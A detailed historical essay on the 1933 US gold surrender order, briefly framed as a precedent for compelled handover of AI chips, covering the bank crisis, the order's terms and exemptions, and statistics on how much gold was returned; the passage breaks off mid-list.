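# The 1933 US Gold Surrender Order as a Precedent for the Compelled Handover of AI Chips

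## Gold and the banking crisis of March 1933

In April 1933 President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered people in the United States to hand most of their gold to the banking system in exchange for other money. A draft treaty published in 2025 would have governments gather privately owned AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, into monitored facilities. The lessons of the gold order for a government that had to collect chips depend on what gold was to its owners in 1933 and why the government wanted it.

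### The gold standard

Under a gold standard, a government fixes the value of its money as a weight of gold and exchanges one for the other on demand. The United States had done this in practice since the 1830s and by law since 1900, according to *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, an essay by Richardson, Komai and Gou on the Federal Reserve's history website. Anyone could exchange paper dollars for gold through a bank at $20.67 per ounce of pure gold. The banks drew their gold from the twelve Federal Reserve Banks, the regional central banks that hold commercial banks' reserves and issue currency.

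People held gold in three forms. Gold coin was ordinary minted money. Gold bullion meant bars, which a wealthy owner might leave in a bank's vault; one New Yorker, Frederick Barber Campbell, had 27 of them at the Chase National Bank. Gold certificates were paper notes that entitled the bearer to gold coin in the Treasury. The small certificates printed from 1928 looked much like any other banknote, so a person could own gold in this form without thinking about it.

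The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) for March reports that $571 million in gold coin and $650 million in gold certificates were outside the Treasury and the reserve banks at the end of February, together a little under a fifth of the $6.5 billion of money in circulation. These figures include gold held by commercial banks as well as households, but exclude bars like Campbell's because bullion did not circulate as money.

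Government bonds and private debts could also contain a gold clause, a promise of payment in gold coin or in money equal to a fixed weight of gold. The clause protected the lender if the government made the dollar worth less gold. If the price of an ounce doubled, a borrower who owed $1,000 under a gold clause would then owe $2,000 in paper money. The lender held a promise, with no metal to surrender, but a government that wanted to change the price of gold had to deal with the promise too. Congress voided gold clauses on June 5, 1933, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

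Federal law required the reserve banks to hold gold worth 40 percent of the notes they issued, so each dollar of gold that left their vaults lowered the maximum they could issue by $2.50. Bankers called the gold above the legal minimum "free gold". When it ran low, the reserve banks usually raised interest rates, which drew deposits back into American banks and foreign money into the country. In a depression, higher rates did harm by making credit more expensive while banks were failing.

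A panic reduced the reserve banks' gold while increasing the amount they needed, because some customers wanted gold and others wanted notes that had to be backed by gold. During February 1933 the reserve banks' gold fell from $3.26 billion to $2.95 billion while their notes in circulation rose from $2.73 billion to $3.42 billion. Gold therefore fell from 119 percent of the notes to 86 percent. That was still far above the required 40 percent, even allowing for the further reserves that the banks needed against deposits. But the twelve banks held their gold separately, and most of the withdrawals came from one of them.

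### From the February withdrawals to the bank holiday

On February 14 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks. Maryland followed on February 25, then a large number of other states, and each closure gave depositors elsewhere a reason to withdraw their money before their own banks closed. Most of them wanted paper money, and gold coin and certificates made up about $150 million of the $900 million increase in money in circulation in February.

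The heavier drain on gold was in New York. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run*, used daily records of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that earlier historians had not used. He found that the bank's gold reserves fell from $965 million on February 1 to $711 million on March 1 and $381 million on March 4, a loss of 61 percent in just over a month. Over the same weeks, the gold the bank had earmarked (set aside in its vault as the property of other owners, such as foreign central banks) rose by $294 million. Foreigners still had more than $600 million on deposit in New York City banks, which they could try to exchange for gold.

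Wigmore's explanation is that people expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar by raising the price of gold. Farm prices had collapsed, and farm-state politicians wanted cheaper money to lift them. The Senate voted down a devaluation amendment by 56 to 18 in January, but Roosevelt, not yet in office, was openly consulting advocates of the idea. That same month he told an emissary of the publisher William Randolph Hearst that he might resort to "decreasing the amount of gold in the dollar". Senator Carter Glass turned down the post of Treasury Secretary on February 19 because Roosevelt would not promise to leave the dollar alone. Anyone who took these signs seriously had little to lose by holding gold at $20.67, since he would gain if the price rose and could otherwise change the gold back into dollars, losing only some interest.

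The rest of the Federal Reserve System could have helped the New York reserve bank but for several days would not do so. On March 3 the Chicago reserve bank refused to take $100 million of government securities from New York in exchange for reserves, and on March 4 the Federal Reserve Board declined to compel it. The New York bank's directors resolved to stop paying out gold if they could get neither legislation nor a bank holiday. Governor Herbert Lehman closed the state's banks on the morning of March 4, the day Roosevelt took office. George Harrison, who ran the New York bank, told Glass the next day that if the bank had opened on Saturday and Monday "we might conceivably have lost every dollar of our reserve".

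Older accounts emphasise causes other than gold. Wigmore reports that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for failing to buy government securities on a large scale, and that Susan Estabrook Kennedy stressed domestic blows to confidence in the banks. He does not reject these causes, which adequately explain why banks closed in Michigan or Maryland. His claim is about New York and the timing of the crisis, and there the evidence favours him. When the banks shut, the New York reserve bank could still have issued $9 billion in currency, and the city's large commercial banks held $5.7 billion in liquid assets against $5.8 billion of demand deposits and Federal Reserve borrowings. They could have paid nearly everyone in paper, but gold ran short.

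At one in the morning on Monday, March 6, Roosevelt proclaimed a national bank holiday, to run through Thursday. He cited "heavy and unwarranted withdrawals of gold and currency" for hoarding, and speculation against the dollar abroad. During the holiday no bank could pay out, export or earmark gold, silver or currency, or do other banking business, except as the Treasury allowed. The Treasury soon let banks make change, cash government cheques and pay out money for food and wages, but each time it barred them from paying out gold or gold certificates. It also let customers visit their safe deposit boxes, so people could still reach gold they already held.

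Bankers were the first people the government required to give up gold. On March 7 the Treasury told the reserve banks not to help a member bank until it had handed over all its gold and gold certificates in exchange for other money or credit. A few days later it allowed federal land banks, home loan banks and similar lenders to reopen on condition that they deliver their gold within thirty days. These institutions needed a licence or a loan to stay in business, which gave the Treasury leverage over them that it did not have over households with gold coins.

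### The two powers in the Emergency Banking Act

Roosevelt had issued the March 6 proclamation under section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime statute from October 1917. Its use against a peacetime bank run was open to doubt, and Congress removed that doubt on March 9 by passing the Emergency Banking Act. Section 1 approved everything that Roosevelt and the Treasury Secretary had done under 5(b) since March 4. Congress passed the Act on the day Roosevelt asked for it. The House had only one copy of the bill, which was read aloud, and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening.

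The next two sections both concern gold, and they are easy to run together. Each gave a different official a different power.

| | Section 2 | Section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Law it amended | Trading with the Enemy Act, section 5(b) | Federal Reserve Act, section 11 |
| Who holds the power | The President, or an agency he designates | The Secretary of the Treasury |
| When it applies | In war, or in a national emergency that the President declares | When the Secretary judges it necessary to protect the currency system |
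| What it allows | Investigating, regulating or prohibiting the export, hoarding, melting or earmarking of gold, silver and currency, along with foreign exchange dealings and bank transfers; demanding information under oath | Requiring any or all persons to deliver any or all of their gold coin, bullion and certificates to the Treasurer |
| Payment to the owner | None mentioned | An equivalent amount of other coin or currency, plus transport costs |
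| Penalty | Up to $10,000 and ten years in prison, for wilful violation | Twice the value of the gold withheld, which the Secretary may sue to collect |

Section 2 let the President forbid people to hoard gold and punish those who did. Section 3 let the Secretary order every owner to hand in their gold, whether or not they had hoarded it, and required him to pay for what he received. Congress set no minimum holding or deadline in section 3, leaving both to the Secretary.

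Roosevelt's order of April 5 combined elements of sections 2 and 3. He cited only section 2 as his authority and framed the order as a ban on hoarding, but its central command was to deliver gold, and it promised payment in almost the same words as section 3. Relying on section 2 exposed violators to prison. In *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York*, Woolsey (1933), a federal district judge, dismissed the charge that Campbell, the owner of the 27 bars, had failed to deliver his gold, because Congress had given the power to requisition it to the Secretary of the Treasury and the President had issued the order. Six weeks after the ruling, the Secretary issued his own delivery order under section 3, the U.S. Treasury's *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury*.

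### Why the government wanted the gold

In March the administration said it was restricting gold to stop hoarding. Gold in private hands could not support the currency, and every withdrawal gave other depositors cause to worry. On March 10 Roosevelt forbade gold exports and gold payments by banks except under licence, a ban that outlasted the bank holiday. In a statement the next day, which the Federal Reserve Board reprinted, the Treasury said the embargo was meant "to prevent gold hoarding". It said the target was people who kept "quantities of gold" and so obstructed the recovery of confidence, not someone with a few gold certificates in his roll of notes. In his radio address of March 12, Roosevelt described a rush to turn deposits into currency or gold and assured listeners that money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. He did not mention the price of gold.

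Another explanation, from Richardson and colleagues, is that the gold measures of 1933 were the first phase of a programme to raise American prices, above all for crops such as wheat and cotton, to their 1926 level. Higher prices would make debts easier to repay, which would also help the banks. The government could not pursue this policy for long while anyone could demand gold at $20.67 an ounce, because the Federal Reserve would have to tighten credit to protect its gold. In April the administration stopped the conversion of dollars into gold and banned most gold exports. In May Congress let the President cut the gold content of the dollar by as much as half, and in January 1934 the official price rose to $35.

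Wigmore directly links the surrender of gold to this programme. Between April 18 and the end of July the dollar fell in small steps to roughly $35 an ounce of gold, and he argues that without the restrictions on gold and foreign exchange each step would have set off huge speculative flows like those of February. With private gold off the market, few people inside the country could bet against the dollar. Most later economists think the reflation worked. Richardson and colleagues list Friedman and Schwartz, Allan Meltzer, Christina Romer and Ben Bernanke among those who credit it with speeding the recovery. They give most weight to Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, who found that the leading industrial countries began to recover when they left gold and let prices rise. Critics at the time called the policy immoral and predicted a runaway boom. None of this establishes what Roosevelt intended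 in April, since a policy can have benefits its author did not plan.

The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that hoarding explains March more fully than it explains April. The embargo on payments had stopped the drain through the banks before anyone had to surrender gold held at home. By March 31 the New York reserve bank's gold was back to $891 million, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (April 1933) reported that $645 million in coin and certificates had been returned to the reserve banks between March 4 and April 5. Richardson and colleagues write that the administration at first held back its powers, then used them because outflows continued. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, or with Wigmore's finding that licensed exports in April came to only $9.6 million. Some gold was still hoarded, and a government worried about a fresh panic had reason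 to want it. But a government that meant to raise the price of gold had a stronger reason, and it needed to act before the price rose.

Rauchway, a historian of Roosevelt's monetary policy, points out in *Panic and confidence*, a reply to Wigmore, that depositors brought back a great deal of gold while the government was refusing to exchange dollars for it. This fits Wigmore's account badly, because people who had withdrawn gold for fear of devaluation should have kept it hidden once the government took its first steps towards devaluation. Rauchway takes the returns as a sign that the new administration's actions restored confidence, even though people had supposedly feared those actions. Confidence may not be the whole explanation, since from March 8 the Federal Reserve Board was also collecting the names of people who had withdrawn gold and not returned it.

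## What Executive Order 6102 required

Many owners had returned gold to the banks during March, but no federal rule yet required households to do so. On April 5, *Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) prohibited the hoarding of gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates in the continental United States and required owners to deliver what they held by May 1.

The Federal Reserve, whose banks would collect the gold, checked the order's wording in advance. A confidential draft dated April 3, Roosevelt's *Forbidding the Hoarding of Gold Coin, Gold Bullion and Gold Certificates* (1933), matches the final order almost word for word. According to a memorandum filed with it, the Federal Reserve Board approved an amended draft that afternoon. The next morning, two officials compared the proposed order with the approved text and initialled a copy.

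### The duty to deliver

The order applied the same rules to every "person", which it defined as any individual, partnership, association or corporation, regardless of citizenship. They had to surrender the gold they owned wherever it was kept, whether as coins at home or bars in a bank's vault. The ban on hoarding covered only the continental United States, not territories such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

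The order covered only gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates, so people could keep wedding rings and gold watches. They had to distinguish gold certificates from Federal Reserve notes, which were also redeemable in gold but did not have to be surrendered. According to a public notice of the order, people could identify a gold certificate by the words "GOLD CERTIFICATE" and by a serial number and Treasury seal in yellow ink.

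Roosevelt defined hoarding as the withdrawal and withholding of gold from "the recognized and customary channels of trade". This plainly covered someone who had withdrawn their bank balance in gold coin in February, but arguably not someone who had inherited coins in 1910 and withdrawn nothing. Both had to deliver their gold, because section 2 of the order applied to all the gold a person owned, however they had acquired it. After the definition, the word "hoarding" appears in the regulations only once, in the exemption for licensed transactions.

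People had until May 1 to deliver any gold they owned on April 5 or acquired by April 28. Anyone who acquired gold after April 28 had three days from receipt to deliver it, and this rule applied "until otherwise ordered". A shopkeeper who accepted a gold coin in June would have had to hand it to a bank within three days, unless he could count it towards the small amount that the order let everyone keep. Gold coin could therefore still change hands, but nobody could lawfully build up a stock of it.

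### The exemptions

Section 2 contains four lettered exemptions. Roosevelt gave no reasons for them in the order, but the problem behind each is fairly plain.

The order let dentists, jewellers and sign-makers, who used gold as a material, keep what they needed within a reasonable time for "legitimate and customary use in industry, profession or art". Mines and refineries acquired new gold every working day, some of it still in ore, which a mining company would have had to deliver to a bank without an exemption. The order therefore also exempted all unrefined gold, along with stocks "in reasonable amounts" for the usual needs of the trade.

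The small-holding exemption let each person keep up to $100 in gold coin and gold certificates combined. That was five $20 gold pieces (double eagles), which contained a little under five ounces of gold. The exemption was in keeping with the Treasury's assurance in March that small holders were not its target, and it spared banks many deliveries too small to be worth handling. It did not cover bullion, so the owner of a single bar worth $50 had to hand it in unless he could claim another exemption.

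The wording leaves some doubt about whether people who owned more than $100 could keep the first $100 or lost the allowance altogether. Contemporaries seem to have thought they could keep it. United P.A.'s *America's Gold*, a news agency report sent from Washington on the day of the order, described it as a demand for all gold over $100.

The lettered paragraph that set the $100 allowance also exempted rare coins. An owner could keep any number of gold coins with "a recognized special value to collectors", whatever their face value. A bank would have paid only face value for such a coin, so a collector who had to surrender it would have lost whatever he had paid above that. Coin World's *Government calls in American gold* (2015) summarises the rule as permission to keep $100 in "gold coin, jewelry and numismatic items", but the limit applied only to ordinary coin and certificates, and the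 order did not cover jewellery.

The order exempted coin and bullion earmarked or held in trust for a recognised foreign government, a foreign central bank or the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel institution through which central banks deal with one another. Foreign governments and central banks kept gold in New York, and demanding it would have meant seizing other states' reserves. The exemption did not cover private foreigners, so by its wording the order treated a Swiss company with coins in a New York vault like any other corporation.

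The last exemption was a catch-all for coin and bullion the Treasury had licensed for "other proper transactions (not involving hoarding)". Roosevelt's examples were gold imported for re-export and gold whose owner was waiting for a decision on an export licence. Without an exemption for re-exports, merchants would have expected the government to take any gold they landed in New York and would have sent it elsewhere.

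### Who decided what was reasonable

The only number in the four exemptions is a $100 limit. The other limits depend on adjectives such as reasonable, usual, customary, legitimate, proper and recognised. The order did not specify whether a dentist could keep one month's gold or twelve, or who had to recognise a coin's special value to collectors. Section 8 let the Secretary of the Treasury issue whatever further regulations he thought necessary, and grant licences through any officers or agencies he chose. Treasury officials and the reserve banks that worked with them would therefore set the actual limits.

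This suited a government that had drafted its rules in a few weeks. The same clause could cover both a dental surgery and a gold mine, and the Treasury could adjust the limits without asking the President for a new order. But only the catch-all exemption required a licence. For the others, owners had to judge for themselves what they could keep, and an official might later disagree. The order gave them some protection by punishing only those who violated it "willfully". A dentist who had kept somewhat too much in good faith could argue that he had committed no crime, but a man who had buried 200 double eagles in his garden would have had difficulty doing so.

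### The payment clause

Section 4 required a bank receiving gold to pay for it with "an equivalent amount of any other form of coin or currency" issued under United States law. The order names no price per ounce, though summaries of it often give the price as $20.67.

The order did not need to set a price for gold coin and certificates. A $20 gold piece or certificate had its amount on its face, and the owner received $20 in other money. Bullion had no face value, so its equivalent had to come from the legal definition of the dollar. Since 1900 the statutory gold dollar had been 23.22 grains of pure gold. A troy ounce is 480 grains, so an ounce of pure gold was worth $20.67.

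Officials did read the equivalence this way, at least by the end of the year. On December 30, after the Secretary of the Treasury had issued his own delivery order, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Instructions from Treasury Department in Connection with Order of Secretary of Treasury* (1933) authorized member banks to pay, on the Treasury's behalf, dollar for dollar for coin and certificates and $20.67 per ounce of pure gold for bullion.

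The clause does not work well for foreign coins. The order did not restrict "gold coin" to American coin, but a British sovereign has no dollar value stamped on it. A bank would presumably have weighed it and paid for it as if it were bullion.

"Equivalent" thus meant an equal number of dollars at the official rate. The owner could not insist on a particular kind of money or ask for gold certificates, since he would have had to deliver those too. The order set up no valuation process or appeal. It also gave him no share in any later rise in the price of gold, an omission that became important only when the government raised the price in January 1934. The bank had to pay when it received the gold, so a customer could expect to leave the counter with his money.

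### Collection through the banks

Roosevelt used existing banks to collect the gold instead of creating a new agency. Owners could take it to any of the twelve Federal Reserve Banks, their branches or agencies, or any member bank (a commercial bank that belonged to the Federal Reserve System). Member banks paid owners for the gold and had to deliver it, along with their own, to the reserve bank of their district for credit or payment. Banks outside the System did not collect gold under the order and had to deliver their own, as other corporations did.

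On April 5, the day the order was signed, the governor of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis sent the full text to every member and nonmember bank in his district. The circular survives as the bank's *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933).

The Treasury would pay the reasonable costs of transporting the gold, including insurance and protection, with money Congress had provided in the Emergency Banking Act. Owners had to produce satisfactory evidence of what they had spent and could get voucher forms from a Federal Reserve bank. Someone delivering three coins probably would not have bothered to claim, but for a mining company or country bank sending gold several hundred miles, the promise removed a real expense and a ready excuse for not complying.

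Owners who could not meet the deadline without "extraordinary hardship or difficulty" could ask the Secretary of the Treasury for more time. They had to apply in writing and under oath, through a reserve bank, and state how much gold they had, where it was, how long they needed and why. The Secretary could refuse. Whether or not this was intended, each application gave the government a sworn record of the applicant's gold and its location.

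Apart from these applications, the order did not require anyone to declare their holdings. A bank clerk who accepted $300 in coin had no duty to ask whether the customer had another $3,000 at home. Roosevelt could have made every owner report their gold, since he had the power to demand information under oath. The Federal Reserve Board was collecting the names of people who had recently withdrawn gold from banks, but this list missed those who had owned it for years.

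The order required owners to bring their gold to a bank, and the government relied on them to do it. None of the order's nine sections authorised officials to enter houses or open safe deposit boxes. In a hoax version that has circulated since the 1990s, the government sealed every box and let owners open them only in front of a tax agent. The hoax opens with words from the real order, which may be why people have believed it, but the passage about the boxes is invented.

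The criminal penalties of the Emergency Banking Act backed up that reliance, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. Corporations could only be fined, but any officer, director or agent who knowingly took part in a company's violation faced the same penalties as an individual. The maximum did not vary with the amount of gold, so a person who kept back $300 faced the same maximum sentence as one who kept back $300,000, and a judge would have to make the sentence proportionate. Under the Treasury Secretary's separate power to requisition gold, the penalty for withholding $300 would have been $600. The April order did not provide for forfeiture of gold that an owner failed to deliver.

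### Licences and the order of April 20

The order also allowed banks to release gold. Since March 10 they had been unable to pay it out without a licence, which inconvenienced manufacturers who bought their gold there. Section 8 let the Treasury license reserve banks and member banks to release coin and bullion to people who needed it for industry, for foreign official holders or for other proper transactions. United P.A. gave this nearly as much prominence as the campaign against hoarding, reporting that the order would ease the embargo for legitimate trade.

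Roosevelt tightened one side of this arrangement and loosened the other in *Executive Order (no. 6111)* (1933), which he issued on April 20, eleven days before the deadline. It prohibited exports of gold, and any new earmarking for foreign account, except for exports under licence. The Treasury could license four kinds of export:

- gold already earmarked or held in trust for foreign governments, central banks or the Bank for International Settlements;
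- gold imported for re-export, and reasonable amounts for refiners who had agreed to export what they refined;
- gold needed to fulfil a contract from before April 20, if the applicant had delivered his gold under the April 5 order;
- transactions that the Secretary, with the President's approval, thought necessary in the public interest.

The order also gave the Secretary control over foreign exchange dealings and transfers of credit abroad, and let him demand sworn information about them. This blocked the obvious way to avoid the gold rules, which was to convert dollars into a foreign currency that might keep its value.

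The important change for domestic owners concerned licences to obtain gold from the banks. Under the April 5 order, the Secretary could grant or refuse these as he saw fit. The later order entitled anyone who held gold, or had delivered it, to a licence for up to the same amount if he needed it for a purpose the earlier order allowed. A manufacturer unsure how much he could reasonably keep now risked little by delivering too much, because he could get it back. Compliance also became a condition of exporting gold under an old contract. Both orders lasted until August 28, when a new order replaced them (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Executive Order Relating to the Hoarding, Earmarking and Export of Gold*, 1933).

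### Three owners

The order let each person keep $100 in gold coin and certificates combined, and it had no rule for families. A hypothetical married couple with $400 in gold coin, held as twenty double eagles, shows how this worked. If the husband owned all the coins, he could keep five and had to take the other fifteen to a bank by May 1, where he would receive $300 in notes or other money. If he and his wife owned ten each, each could keep five, so the household would deliver $200 and keep $200. The husband could not safely keep more by giving coins to his children in mid-April, because the order covered gold "now owned" on April 5. The results would be the same if some of the $400 were in gold certificates.

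A dentist who has 30 ounces of pure gold and uses two ounces a month may keep what his practice needs within a reasonable time, which the order does not define. If that means three months, he keeps six ounces and delivers 24, for which a bank pays about $496. If it means six months, he keeps twelve ounces and delivers 18, for about $372. The $100 allowance does not cover bullion, so he cannot use it to keep more of this gold, but he could also keep $100 in gold coin. If he delivers 24 ounces and later runs short, the April 20 order entitles him to a licence for up to 24 ounces from a bank, for use in his practice.

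Suppose a collector owned gold coins with a total face value of $500, of which $200 was in scarce coins that dealers sold at a premium and $300 was in common $20 double eagles. He could keep all the scarce coins, and because they did not count toward his $100 allowance, he could also keep five of the double eagles. He would have to deliver the other ten for $200. A double eagle of a common date in unusually fine condition, for which another collector might pay $25, would be harder to classify. The order had no list of rare coins and no cut-off by age or price, so he would have to decide whether that premium amounted to a "recognized special value". If he was too cautious and took the coin to the bank, he would receive $20 for it.

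## How much gold came back, and when

The order gave owners until May 1 to deliver their gold, but about three quarters of the gold that came back in 1933 had reached the banks by the day Roosevelt signed it.

### The pressure in March

The bank holiday barred banks from paying out gold, under threat of fines and prison, but it did not require people to return gold they had already withdrawn, as the New York Fed librarian Tao (2012) points out in *Historical Echoes*, citing the Federal Reserve's own account. Newspapers blurred the distinction. *Hoarders Suddenly Act*, a Press Association cable sent from New York on March 10, described hoarded gold as "a passport to prison". People took double eagles to the banks in vanity bags, along with five-dollar pieces that had hung on Christmas trees. Some offered watches and gold teeth, which no rule ever covered. One man telephoned a New York bank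 to report that he had $700,000 in gold, which would have weighed more than a ton if it was in coin.

The threat to publish names was more precisely aimed. On March 8 the Federal Reserve Board asked the reserve banks to list people who had recently withdrawn gold and had not redeposited it by March 13. It also told them to publicise the request, according to its annual report for 1933. The Board later moved the deadline to March 27. A letter that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1933) sent to banks in its district on March 18 preserves the final wording. It asked for the names and addresses of everyone who had withdrawn gold coin or certificates since February 1 and had not redeposited them by the deadline. Owners could therefore stay off the list by returning their gold in time.

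The lists were bound to have gaps, and the letter asked only for what banks were "able to obtain". A bank could probably name a depositor who had closed an account and left with $5,000 in coin, but probably not one who had received a few gold certificates among other notes. Owners did not know how much the banks could reconstruct. The Press Association reported that the Board wanted the names of everyone who had obtained gold in the past two years, a much longer period than the March 18 letter covered. Officials were still interested in names after the deadline. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Further Information from the Secretary of the Treasury* (1934), a circular from the following February, concerned the names and addresses of people delivering gold.

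### What came back in each period

Tao quotes the Federal Reserve's figures for coin and certificates returned from March 4 to the end of the year. The shares and daily averages below are calculated from them.

| Period in 1933 | Returned | Share of the total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 15 | $370 million | 43% | $31 million |
| March 16 to 31 | $260 million | 30% | $16 million |
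| April to June | $175 million | 20% | $1.9 million |
| July to December | $60 million | 7% | $0.3 million |
| Total | $865 million | 100% | |

By the end of March, $630 million in gold had come back, or 73 percent of the year's total, and by April 5 the amount was $645 million, or 75 percent. The Press Association's cable had reported a prediction that $1 billion would return within a few days, but owners had not returned that much even by the following January.

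The Federal Reserve Board's April Bulletin and the annual report both give a return of $630 million for March, but they divide it differently. The Bulletin lists $370 million of certificates and $260 million of coin, while the annual report lists $370 million for the first half of the month and $260 million for the second. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, or someone preparing the annual report may have mistaken a division by type for a division by date. The Press Association's estimate that $200 million had returned by March 10 makes $370 million by March 15 believable, but the split by date is still less certain than the total.

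### The order or the earlier pressure

The pace of returns suggests that the order did little to speed them up. Between March 31 and April 5 about $15 million came in, or $3 million a day. By May 10, according to the Federal Reserve Board's May Bulletin, the total had reached $770 million, so another $125 million had arrived in the five weeks that included the deadline, or about $3.6 million a day. The first rate is calculated from rounded totals and could easily be wrong by half, but the order clearly produced nothing like the flood of mid-March.

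The contrast is sharper for coin alone. According to the official month-end figures collected in Friedman and Schwartz's *New Deal Changes in the Banking Structure and Monetary Standard* (1980), gold coin outside the Treasury and the reserve banks fell by $258 million between March 4 and the end of March, by $32 million in April, the month of the order, and by only $24 million over the remaining eight months of the year.

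Some of the gold's return in March needs no special explanation, because money of all kinds was flowing back. Rauchway's view that the new administration restored confidence would account for that. Between early February and March 4, the public and the banks drew out $1,830 million of currency, of which $320 million was gold coin and certificates and $1,510 million was other money, mostly Federal Reserve notes. By April 5 about $580 million of the other money had returned, or 38 percent of what had gone out. The $645 million of gold that came back was twice what had gone out. Confidence should have brought back both kinds of money, so something else must have drawn in the extra gold.

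The threat to publish names can explain only part of the gold's return. The people covered by the final request had withdrawn at most about $320 million since February 1. At least $325 million of the gold returned by April 5 must therefore have come from holders who were never at risk of being listed, although some may have believed the newspapers.

Another part came from the member banks, which had to give up their own gold before the reserve banks would help them. Tao quotes a March 11 report in the *Cornell Daily Sun* that member banks were "the principal depositors", though individuals had also returned huge amounts. The Federal Reserve did not separate the gold in bank vaults from the gold of bank customers. So an unknown share of the gold returned in March had already been compelled from banks that needed the government's permission to reopen.

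Gold certificates also returned without anyone deciding to surrender them. Banks could accept certificates but could no longer pay them out, so a certificate that a grocer deposited with his week's takings did not go back into circulation. The government had begun retiring certificates this way in 1917 to concentrate gold in the reserve banks, and by the spring of 1922 it had reduced the amount in circulation from more than $1,300 million to $170 million.

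In its annual report, the Board attributed the return of gold to the end of gold payments, the possible publication of names, and the public's recognition that private gold ought to return to the country's reserves. The Board had threatened to publish the names and had reason to stress the public's goodwill. It gave no evidence of how much each cause mattered.

The April order can account for at most $220 million of the $865 million, about a quarter, and some of that would have come back without it. Owners were under pressure to return the rest too. The compulsion that worked in March came mostly from control over the banks and the expectation of penalties, since anyone who had read about the Treasury Secretary's new power to requisition gold could guess what might follow.

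### Coin and paper

Of the $770 million that had come back by May 10, $300 million was gold coin and $470 million was gold certificates, which were paper. At $20.67 an ounce, the coin contained about 14.5 million ounces of gold, roughly 450 metric tons.

When a household exchanged a $20 gold certificate for a $20 Federal Reserve note, the gold behind the certificate stayed in the Treasury and the household lost its claim to it. This mattered to the government because certificate holders could have demanded the metal if gold payments had resumed, and a rise in its price would have given them a case for being paid more. But these exchanges of one kind of paper for another made up 61 percent of the celebrated return of gold.

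By the end of January 1934, owners had returned 77 percent of the gold certificates that were in circulation on March 4, 1933, and 54 percent of the gold coin, if the official count of the coin was right. Certificates in circulation had fallen from $760 million to $178 million, and coin from $625 million to $287 million.

### The missing $287 million

On January 15, 1934, Roosevelt told Congress that the government had "already called in the gold" of private individuals and corporations. Official statistics still showed more than $300 million in gold coin outside the Treasury and the reserve banks. On December 28, the Treasury Secretary had issued a second order, which ended the $100 allowance, exempted little except rare coins, and set a deadline of January 17. Another $24 million of coin came in during January, as much as in the previous eight months, but the statistics still listed $287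 million as outstanding.

At the end of that month the Federal Reserve dropped the $287 million from its monthly statement of money in circulation. It assumed that most of the coin had been lost, destroyed, exported without record or kept in collections, but accepted that some remained illegally in private hands. It later subtracted the same $287 million from its published figures for 1914 to 1933, as if the coin had been missing throughout that period.

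The official figure for gold coin in people's hands was a running balance of what the authorities knew had entered and left circulation, not a count. Coins that were lost or carried abroad unnoticed therefore remained in the figure. Friedman and Schwartz tested in a footnote whether such losses could add up to $287 million.

They first estimated how much gold coin had been lost. In 1907 the Director of the Mint had revised his estimate of coin in circulation to allow for earlier losses, so they only had to count later ones. An average of $490 million of gold coin was in circulation from then until 1933. They had found that national bank notes, a form of paper money, disappeared at about $1 per $1,000 a year. At that rate, $12.7 million of gold coin would have been lost over the 26 years (490 × 0.001 × 26). They thought the true figure was lower, since gold coins would have disappeared more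 slowly than paper.

Friedman and Schwartz next estimated unrecorded exports, carried mainly by travellers and by immigrants sending money home. They took the relation between these exports and spending on travel and remittances in 1873 to 1900, and applied it to the same spending in 1907 to 1933. This gave $80 million, which they thought might also be too high. The later travel figures included some freight payments, and unrecorded exports were only part of the gap to be explained in the earlier period.

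Finally, owners turned in less than $12 million of coin between June 1934 and June 1960. The three amounts total about $105 million, or 36 percent of the $287 million. Friedman and Schwartz concluded that people had illegally kept "the bulk" of the coin, and they added the $287 million back to their own figures for the period before 1934.

Their case against the Federal Reserve's revision is strong. The revision requires nearly all of the missing coin to have vanished by 1914. If the Mint's estimate of 1907 was sound, losses at their rate would explain only about $3 million of that by 1914, and even the entire $80 million of exports would leave some $200 million unaccounted for. The small amount of coin that people turned in after 1934 is also weak evidence for the revision, because the Treasury paid $20.67 an ounce for it when the official price was $35, so anyone with hidden double eagles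 had good reason to leave them hidden.

The evidence that the remaining coin was illegally withheld is less complete. Friedman and Schwartz gave no estimate for coin in lawful collections, though the rules limited a collector to two coins of each kind until 1954. Their calculation also depends on the Mint's 1907 estimate of the amount of coin, and any overstatement in it would have carried into every later figure.

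In April 1931, before the large withdrawals began, the official figure for gold coin in circulation was only $350 million. It rose to $625 million by March 4, 1933, and fell to $367 million by the end of that month. The amount still out in January 1934 was over four fifths of the April 1931 figure. These totals cannot identify individual coins, but they are consistent with people returning most of the gold they withdrew during the crisis, and with most of the missing coin having left the banks years earlier. Some of the missing coin may have been savings or keepsakes whose owners ignored the order, and some may no longer have existed.

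In a blog post about the footnote, the economist Henderson (2010) suggests that the Federal Reserve revised its figures to avoid admitting how many people had disobeyed. He acknowledges that Friedman and Schwartz did not make that accusation. The Federal Reserve had an ordinary reason to drop gold coin from the monthly statement in January 1934, because the coin was no longer money, and Friedman and Schwartz also exclude it from that date on. Subtracting the coin for earlier years is harder to defend, but a statistician who believed it was lost would have done so for consistency.

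### Calculating a compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of the gold subject to surrender that owners handed over. This rate is uncertain because it is unclear how much of the missing $287 million existed, and nobody recorded how much gold owners kept under the exemptions. Timing also matters, because most of the gold that came back was returned before households had to deliver any.

On March 4, 1933, $625 million of gold coin and $760 million of gold certificates were outside the Treasury and the reserve banks, $1,385 million in all. By January 31, 1934, those amounts had fallen to $287 million and $178 million, or $465 million together. Owners had therefore returned $338 million of coin and $582 million of certificates, a total of $920 million. The end-of-February total of $1,220 million is too low a starting point because holders drew out another $165 million in the next four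 days, and some of that gold also came back.

There are three ways to treat what did not come back:

- **Everything existed.** All the missing coin and certificates were in someone's possession, so the full starting amounts are the base.
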